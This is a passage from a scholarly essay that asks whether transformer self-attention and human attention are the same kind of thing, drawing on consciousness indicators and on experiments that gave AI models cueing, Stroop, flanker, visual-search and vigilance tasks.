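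Bengio, who helped introduce the mechanism, sees a closer connection. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) quotes his suggestion that an attention mechanism like the one from 2014 selects the elements of a conscious thought. He meant sparse attention, which uses only a few items. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and the shared name is not evidence for it. If neuroscientists confirmed it, the two uses of the word would have a mechanism in common.

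### Questions without the word

An eliminativist would drop the question and ask about particular mechanisms and abilities, such as which sentences would change an answer if removed, whether an irrelevant paragraph makes the answer worse, and how many instructions the system can follow at once. Researchers can investigate all of these without deciding whether machines attend.

The case for dropping the word "attention" is in one way stronger in machine learning than it was in psychology. Psychologists use the word both for what they are trying to explain and for what explains it, as Hommel and colleagues complained. In machine learning, the word is used to explain, and it names a component whose workings are known exactly. Anyone can alter the weights and see what happens to the output, so it is clear that self-attention is a cause and not only an effect. When a psychologist and an engineer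 both ask how attention helps a system answer a question, the psychologist may want to know how the system uses the right sentence, while the engineer wants to know what the attention heads contribute.

Engineers have no reason to give up their term among themselves, since they all know the formula. Taylor and Vickers's selective eliminativism fits this situation well. Under it, writers would keep "self-attention" for the operation but avoid the bare word "attention" in arguments about whether machines have minds, where the conclusion depends on what the word means.

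### Would findings about people carry over?

If attention is a natural kind and some machines have it, researchers could expect at least some of what they know about human attention to hold for those machines. On Boyd's account, that requires a common mechanism. Butlin and colleagues see a similarity because attention in the brain often multiplies the activity of neurons, and self-attention also works by multiplication. But neuroscientists often trace the effect in the brain to signals returning from later stages of processing to earlier ones, whereas self-attention compares all the words in parallel. In this respect, the recurrent systems of 2014 were arguably closer to the brain than transformers are. Butlin and colleagues add that different kinds of attention in the brain may have different mechanisms, so it is hard to say which artificial version is closest to "biological attention in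 general".

*From generative AI to the brain* suggests that attention driven by a stimulus could be a variant of self-attention with a smaller range. It describes a key difference between self-attention and attention that a person directs. Neuroscientists usually study the effects of directed attention on early sensory areas separately from how the brain produces the signals that cause them. A transformer has no such division, because the same operation produces and applies the weights.

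So there is little reason to expect a finding about people to hold for transformers just because both "attend". For example, the formula gives no reason to predict an attentional blink in a transformer, which has the whole sequence available at once. Some findings may carry over for other reasons. Any system that has to use one item among many faces some of the same demands, and a language model could reproduce human errors because it learned from what people wrote. A similar result in a machine would therefore not show, on its own, that human and transformer attention belong to one kind.

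*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* raises a related problem about consciousness. A sign of consciousness should raise the odds that a machine is conscious only to the extent that conscious machines are more likely than others to show it. To check an estimate of how much more likely they are, researchers would need machines for which they knew both whether the sign was present and whether the machine was conscious. Attention as selection is easier to check, because researchers can test directly whether a system's answer depends on one item and not on another.

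### Attention in the indicators of consciousness

Which sense of "attention" is meant matters most when people use attention to argue about consciousness. Butlin and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, on the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Three of the indicators mention attention.

Two of the indicators come from global workspace theory, according to which many specialised systems in the brain share information through a workspace with limited capacity, and information is conscious when it is in the workspace. One indicator requires such a workspace and "a selective attention mechanism", which selects what gets in. The other requires this selection to depend on the system's current state, so that it can use its specialised systems one after another. Someone planning a dinner party, for example, might look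 in the fridge, then try to remember what the guests like, then imagine how a dish would taste.

The remaining indicator comes from attention schema theory, which holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. To meet the indicator, a system must have a model that predicts its attention and helps control it. When applying this theory to AI, Butlin and colleagues take attention to be "active control of information flow", and they apply that definition strictly. In one experiment, a small network learned to catch a falling ball by moving a "spotlight" that removed the noise from part of its visual input. They consider the spotlight substantially different from attention because it was a feature of the input, not an internal process that controlled the flow of information.

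All three indicators thus concern selection or its control, so a machine could meet them without alertness or the ability to resolve conflicts between responses. The indicators also do not refer to self-attention. Butlin and colleagues say that neuroscience and machine learning have "their own distinct concepts of attention", with only loose connections between them. Self-attention gives every item a graded weight, whereas in global workspace theory information either enters the workspace or does not. Self-attention also has no built-in model of itself.

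"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (Butlin et al., 2023) found only a relatively weak case that transformer-based language models have *any* of the indicators drawn from global workspace theory. The best candidate for a workspace is the set of vectors that each layer reads and adds to. But this set is as large as the system's input, so it is doubtful that information has to compete for space in it. Information also moves only forward through the layers, so it never returns to the parts that supplied it. A network can therefore have self-attention in every layer and still lack attention as the indicators define it.

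Butlin, Long and others published a new version of the proposal in 2025. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether anyone is in a position to judge that a particular AI system is conscious. It mainly challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, which people could dispute even if they all agreed about attention.

Some researchers who use the indicators do not separate the two concepts. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues recommend testing AI systems for a model of their own attention. They argue that attention is a convenient target because scientists can measure it in people's reaction times and errors, in their brains, and in the mechanisms of an AI system. This assumes that all these methods measure the same thing. Elsewhere they follow Watzl and Mole in treating attention as a way of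 organising a whole mind, and describe it as a changing set of priorities. An attention head's weights are easy to inspect, but they are not the system's priorities. The paper even refers to people's "own self-attention patterns", using the name of a transformer operation to mean a person's priorities.

The test they propose does not depend on the name "attention", though, and would work on a network with no attention heads. Researchers would look inside a system for something that appears to represent its priorities, alter it, and see whether the system's priorities and its reports about them both changed as predicted.

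## What do experiments on AI systems show when the question is divided?

Researchers have given AI systems many of the tasks psychologists use to study attention in people, including cueing, Stroop and visual search. A system that scores like a person may be doing the same job, perhaps even in a similar way, or it may reach the same score in an unrelated way.

### Cueing without an attention component

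Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, tested networks that have no self-attention. A convolutional network checks for the same small patterns all over an image. The ones they tested had no limit on resources and no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. The networks had to detect a tilted line on the left or right of an image. A box cued one side, and when there was a target, it was inside the box 80 per cent of the time.

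The networks detected targets better inside the box than outside it, as people do. The benefit was about as large as an ideal observer's and carried over to cues that were not used in training. A thesis from the same project, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the networks with eighteen people on each of three tasks: cueing, visual search and contextual cueing, in which people learn where targets tend to appear.

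In a 2025 follow-up, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, the team examined the 1.8 million artificial neurons that produced the effect in ten trained networks. Chapman and Denison (2025) explain the result in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*. Since the tilted line usually came with a box around it, the networks learned to detect the combination. When the line appeared without a box, the neurons tuned to the combination were of little use, and performance fell. This produced the effect without anything in the network having to move to the cued place.

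Some of these neurons may have counterparts in animals. "Location-opponent" neurons, for example, responded when the cue and target were both on one side and were inhibited when both were on the other. The researchers reexamined recordings from the superior colliculus of mice doing a cueing task and found such neurons, which no one had reported before. This is some evidence of a similar mechanism, at least in animals with long training. But the networks also had neurons with mixed patterns of response that were not found in the mice.

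Chapman and Denison doubt that this mechanism explains human attention in general. People can use new information immediately, so someone told that their taxi is green can look for green cars without practice. People also benefit from a cue they don't need for the decision. In some experiments, a second signal after the display always correctly indicates which place to report, yet people still do better at the place the earlier cue indicated. A convolutional network trained on this task would not need the earlier cue, because it can process both places fully.

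The networks therefore show that cueing benefits can arise without either a limited resource or a component called attention. This fits Anderson's attempt to explain such benefits by probabilities alone. But in people some benefit remains even with the second signal, which should remove any benefit that comes only from knowing where the target is likely to be.

A recurrent vision transformer uses self-attention and processes a display over several steps. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) reports that such a network detected changes in orientation more accurately, and slightly faster, when a cue was more reliable. The change could occur in any of four places, so a cue that was right 25 per cent of the time was no better than chance, and its effect mostly disappeared. An ideal observer would also ignore such a cue, but people often don't. The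 network's behaviour therefore resembles attention that people direct more than attention that a flash captures.

A network with built-in gating, which lets signals from later stages control earlier ones, has come closer to the flexibility that Chapman and Denison describe. In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, the network was shown eight digits arranged around an arrow and identified the digit the arrow pointed to 99 per cent of the time. It selected the arrow first and then the digit, although its training never specified looking at the arrow. This resembles using a cue to select something much more than detecting a line in a box does, though the network still needed training on the task.

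### Comparing self-attention with human gaze

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared the self-attention weights of vision transformers with people's eye movements. These networks divide an image into small squares and process them much as a language model processes words. The researchers trained 36 networks on about 1.3 million photographs. Half learned to predict labels for the photographs, and the rest learned without labels using DINO, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

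The researchers then gave the networks a 77-second film, frame by frame, that 104 people had watched in an earlier study. They treated the point with the highest weight in each attention head as that head's gaze point. In the twelve-layer networks trained without labels, the five most human-like heads were about as close to the typical human gaze pattern as ordinary adults were. The heads of networks trained with labels were much farther from it.

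Both sets of networks had the same architecture, so self-attention alone did not produce the resemblance. Each twelve-layer network has 72 heads, and the resemblance also came partly from the researchers choosing the ones that best matched people. In the layers they examined most closely, about a sixth of the heads concentrated on faces, most of the others covered whole bodies, and the rest covered the background.

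Even the heads that concentrated on faces differed from people. They spent about 92 per cent of the time on faces, compared with 65 per cent for adults. In a scene with two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between them, but the heads mostly stayed on one boy. The networks received each frame separately, so they had no information about movement. The heads also matched people less closely on nature films.

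A person looks at a face to see it in detail, but these networks receive every square at the same resolution. The peaks in their weights also did not guide any response, so by Wu's standard they would not count as attention. The peaks fall in places similar to where people look, but there is no good evidence that they have the same function as a person's gaze.

### Naming the colour and ignoring the word

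Jin Fan, who led the original study of the Attention Network Test, also helped test language models for executive attention. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Fan showed models images of up to forty colour words, printed in colours that did not match their meanings, and asked them to name the print colours. According to the EurekAlert! press release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o was right 91 per cent of the time with five words and 57 per cent with ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well with twenty words but not with forty.

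Accounts differ on how accurately the two models named the colours of words in lists of forty. The release gives 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for Claude, while *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives 1 and 10 per cent. People stay accurate on long lists. The models named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly, so they could identify the colours and keep their place in a list, but when the strings were words, they read the words instead of naming the colours.

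Both models date from 2024, but EurekAlert! reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. Some systems now write and run a program to identify the colours, and when they do, they tend to make no mistakes. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* gives GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode as an example.

Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, just as people could cheat by blurring their vision so that they cannot read the words. The objection is good if the question is whether a system can suppress an automatic response. But if the question is whether it can give the response its task requires when something in the input favours another, a system that runs a program succeeds, performing the function by a different mechanism.

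Patel attributes the failures to the lack of a mechanism that enforces a goal from the start, and doubts that larger models will develop a general form of such control without one. Wang, Li and colleagues are more optimistic in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025). They tested 47 models that take both images and text on 4,410 problems, which included Stroop tasks, flanker tasks, and photographs with misleading labels, such as a car captioned "This is a truck". Conflict made the models less accurate, but larger models generally handled it better.

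On the hardest problems, small models scored at chance and larger ones scored below chance when there was a conflict. A system that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so one that does worse must be following the misleading information. People show a similar dip when they have to answer before they have had time to overcome their first response. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a model's size as a counterpart to a person's thinking time. However, a large model is not a small model that has had longer to think, so the similarity in behaviour does not show that models and people resolve conflicts in the same way.

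In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks to text and gave them to 54 models with public weights. In their version of the Stroop task, a written label gives the colour. The results of three tasks show that the choice of test matters a lot.

| Measure | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors when the word conflicts with the colour | 5.1 percentage points | 37.1 percentage points |
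| Extra errors when flankers conflict with the target | 5.9 percentage points | 12.5 percentage points |
| Responses on trials that call for holding back | 21.4 per cent | 25.4 per cent |

Every family of models showed more Stroop interference than people did. The differences on the other two tasks were small enough that they could have come from which families were tested. Judged only by the Stroop task, these models would seem very bad at resolving conflict, but they would seem nearly human if judged only by the task of holding back.

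Even two versions of the flanker task can give different impressions. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models had to learn which key went with each letter, such as one key for X and C and another for B and V. They then had to respond only to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. They were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same key, but right only about 40 to 60 per cent of the time when the flankers called for a different key from the middle letter. This version requires a model to apply an arbitrary rule as well as ignore the flankers, so conflict alone may not explain the low scores.

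The wording of the instructions also affects the results. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested six models by asking, "What color is the word in this image?" Most did much worse when the word named a colour other than the one it was printed in, although larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less affected. The question can also mean "Which colour does the word name?", so a model that answers "red" when the word RED is printed in blue may have understood it that way. The interference persisted with other wordings, but its size changed.

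### Searching for combinations of features

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, had 1,250 people and three small Google models search the same images for a yellow square or cube among 4 to 256 items. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the target was the only yellow item, the models made errors less than 5 per cent of the time, however many items there were. When they had to combine features, such as colour and shape, their error rates in large displays rose to 40 to 50 per cent in the hardest conditions, which is close to guessing.

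Across 18 kinds of display, the models' error rates correlated with people's at .82, but this similarity is weak evidence of why people find a search hard. If some displays give any observer less useful information, that alone could lead both people and models to make more errors on them, even if they search in different ways. The models also have no peripheral vision, because they receive the whole image at one resolution. People did best when the target was near the centre, while the models' accuracy hardly depended on its position.

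One result gives better evidence about selection. In one condition, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, they also included blue circles. With a target among 128 items, 65 items were yellow in the first condition and only 43 in the second, so a person who considers only yellow items has fewer to check in the second. The second condition was easier for people but harder for the models, which suggests that people used colour to narrow their search and that these models did not.

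The models also tended to favour one answer when a display was complicated. In the hardest three-dimensional displays, they missed up to 79 per cent of the targets but were almost always right when there was no target, which is consistent with usually answering "absent". In another condition, they tended to answer "present". *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also found that simpler models often answered "false" by default. People who are unsure can search for longer, which a model that must answer immediately cannot do.

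Newer models can write out reasoning before they answer. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) used the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that these models produced as a counterpart to reaction time. In one task, the target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, two older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, scored about 50 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026, scored 98 per cent. The older models' failure to combine features in this task was therefore not a general limit of transformers.

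When the target had a unique colour, GPT-5.5 wrote no more reasoning as the number of items increased, just as people take no longer to find it. When it had to combine colour and shape, it wrote more reasoning as items were added. The table compares how much reasoning each extra item added with the results for people in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, which used similar but not identical displays.

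| Search | People, target present | People, target absent | GPT-5.5, target present | GPT-5.5, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and another feature | 9 ms | 26 ms | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| Shapes made of the same strokes | 43 ms | 95 ms | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

People take longer to confirm that a target is absent than to find one that is present. GPT-5.5 did the opposite in the first search, perhaps because it spent extra effort checking a target it had already found. In the second search, for a black T among black Ls, it showed the same pattern as people, which counts against Wick's treatment of the reversal as a general difference between models and people.

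Its reasoning on trials without a target also grew much more slowly when colour was available. It may have used colour to rule out items, as people did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two displays also contained different distractors. A better test would change only the colours.

If GPT-5.5 does search in stages, the stages depend on more than self-attention, because the whole network runs again for each token and can use the tokens already written. This might serve some of the same functions as moving the eyes or attention from item to item, but the mechanism is quite different. Claude Opus 4.8 was accurate while usually writing only about five tokens, so long written reasoning is not always necessary.

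That model had trouble judging whether a display of vertical bars included a tilted one, which people find easy because the tilted bar stands out. When there was no tilted bar, it correctly said "no" on only 51 of 100 trials. GPT-5.5 was right every time, but wrote more than three times as much as when it confirmed that a display of tilted bars had no vertical one. The two conditions used different questions, so the words "tilted" and "vertical" may have contributed to the result.

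Models' capacity limits also differ from people's in memory tasks. Hou and colleagues found that models correctly repeated 75 per cent of nine-digit lists, compared with 33 per cent for people. But models correctly reversed only 61 per cent of three-digit lists, compared with 96 per cent for people. The digits remained in the models' input, so the repetition result does not measure how much they can hold in memory. The reversal result shows that a model can have all the information available and still fail to use it as the task requires.

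### Can a machine be alert?

Researchers have studied alertness much less in machines. No published experiment may have tested an AI system for alerting as the Attention Network Test does, by measuring the benefit of a warning that gives no information about where the target will appear. Hou and colleagues kept the cues in their flanker task but presented them as text, without the timing. A warning helps people because it gives them time to prepare, and a model that receives the cue and the target together has no time between them.

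Patel told Dolan that the group wanted to test whether models had alerting, orienting and executive control. Patel also says that the Stroop task specifically tests conflict resolution. TechRadar reports that the researchers still concluded that transformers need "sophisticated alerting, orienting, and executive control networks". They may be right, but poor performance at naming colours cannot show that a system lacks alerting.

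*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) comes closest to a study of sustained vigilance. Models that write long texts tend to repeat themselves and stop following their instructions. The paper measures this "fatigue" in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters using three signals, including a decline in the self-attention weight on the original prompt.

The prompt's share of attention should decline somewhat as the text grows, because self-attention weights must add up to 1. If the prompt is 100 words long and every word gets an equal score, the prompt gets half the weight after the model has written 100 words and a tenth after it has written 900. A trained model does not score every word equally, but the prompt still has to share the weight with more words as the text grows.

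A sentry's vigilance can fade even when nothing happens, whereas the model's deterioration depends on how much text it has produced, and an hour's pause between two words would not add to it. Both do a task worse as it goes on, but there is little reason to think the cause is the same. A closer test would warn a video-monitoring system before each faint target and vary the interval between warning and target to see whether time to prepare helped.

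### Different answers about one system

GPT-4o's results differed sharply from task to task. It always found a red T among black ones, but scored at chance when it had to combine colour and shape among 32 letters. It named most colours correctly in a list of five words in mismatched colours, but only about half in a list of ten. A yes-or-no answer to whether GPT-4o attends would therefore be misleading, because it can pick out a target by its colour but lacks other abilities that a "yes" would suggest.

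The problem remains in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 could find a target that combined two features, but could not reliably tell that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted bar. A single answer about that model would be misleading even for visual search alone.

Hou and colleagues' results provide some evidence that attention is one kind of thing, because models that did well on one of their 13 tasks tended to do well on others. Two dimensions accounted for much of what the scores had in common, and the first was closely related to model size. But the tasks included judging what characters in a story believe and rating confidence in answers to general-knowledge questions. The shared dimension therefore resembles general intelligence more than attention, which is the same difficulty that general factors raise in human studies.

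To look for more specific abilities, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups. One group, cognitive control, consisted of the Stroop, flanker and response inhibition tasks. They then tried to predict how families of models would do on each task. Scores on other tasks in the same group did not reliably improve the predictions more than scores on the same number of randomly chosen tasks.

If executive attention were a natural kind in these models, results on one test of it should have helped predict results on the others. The grouping may have failed because the text versions of the tasks measure the abilities badly, or because 23 families are too few. But if the result holds up, asking separately about selection, conflict and alertness will not divide the question finely enough.
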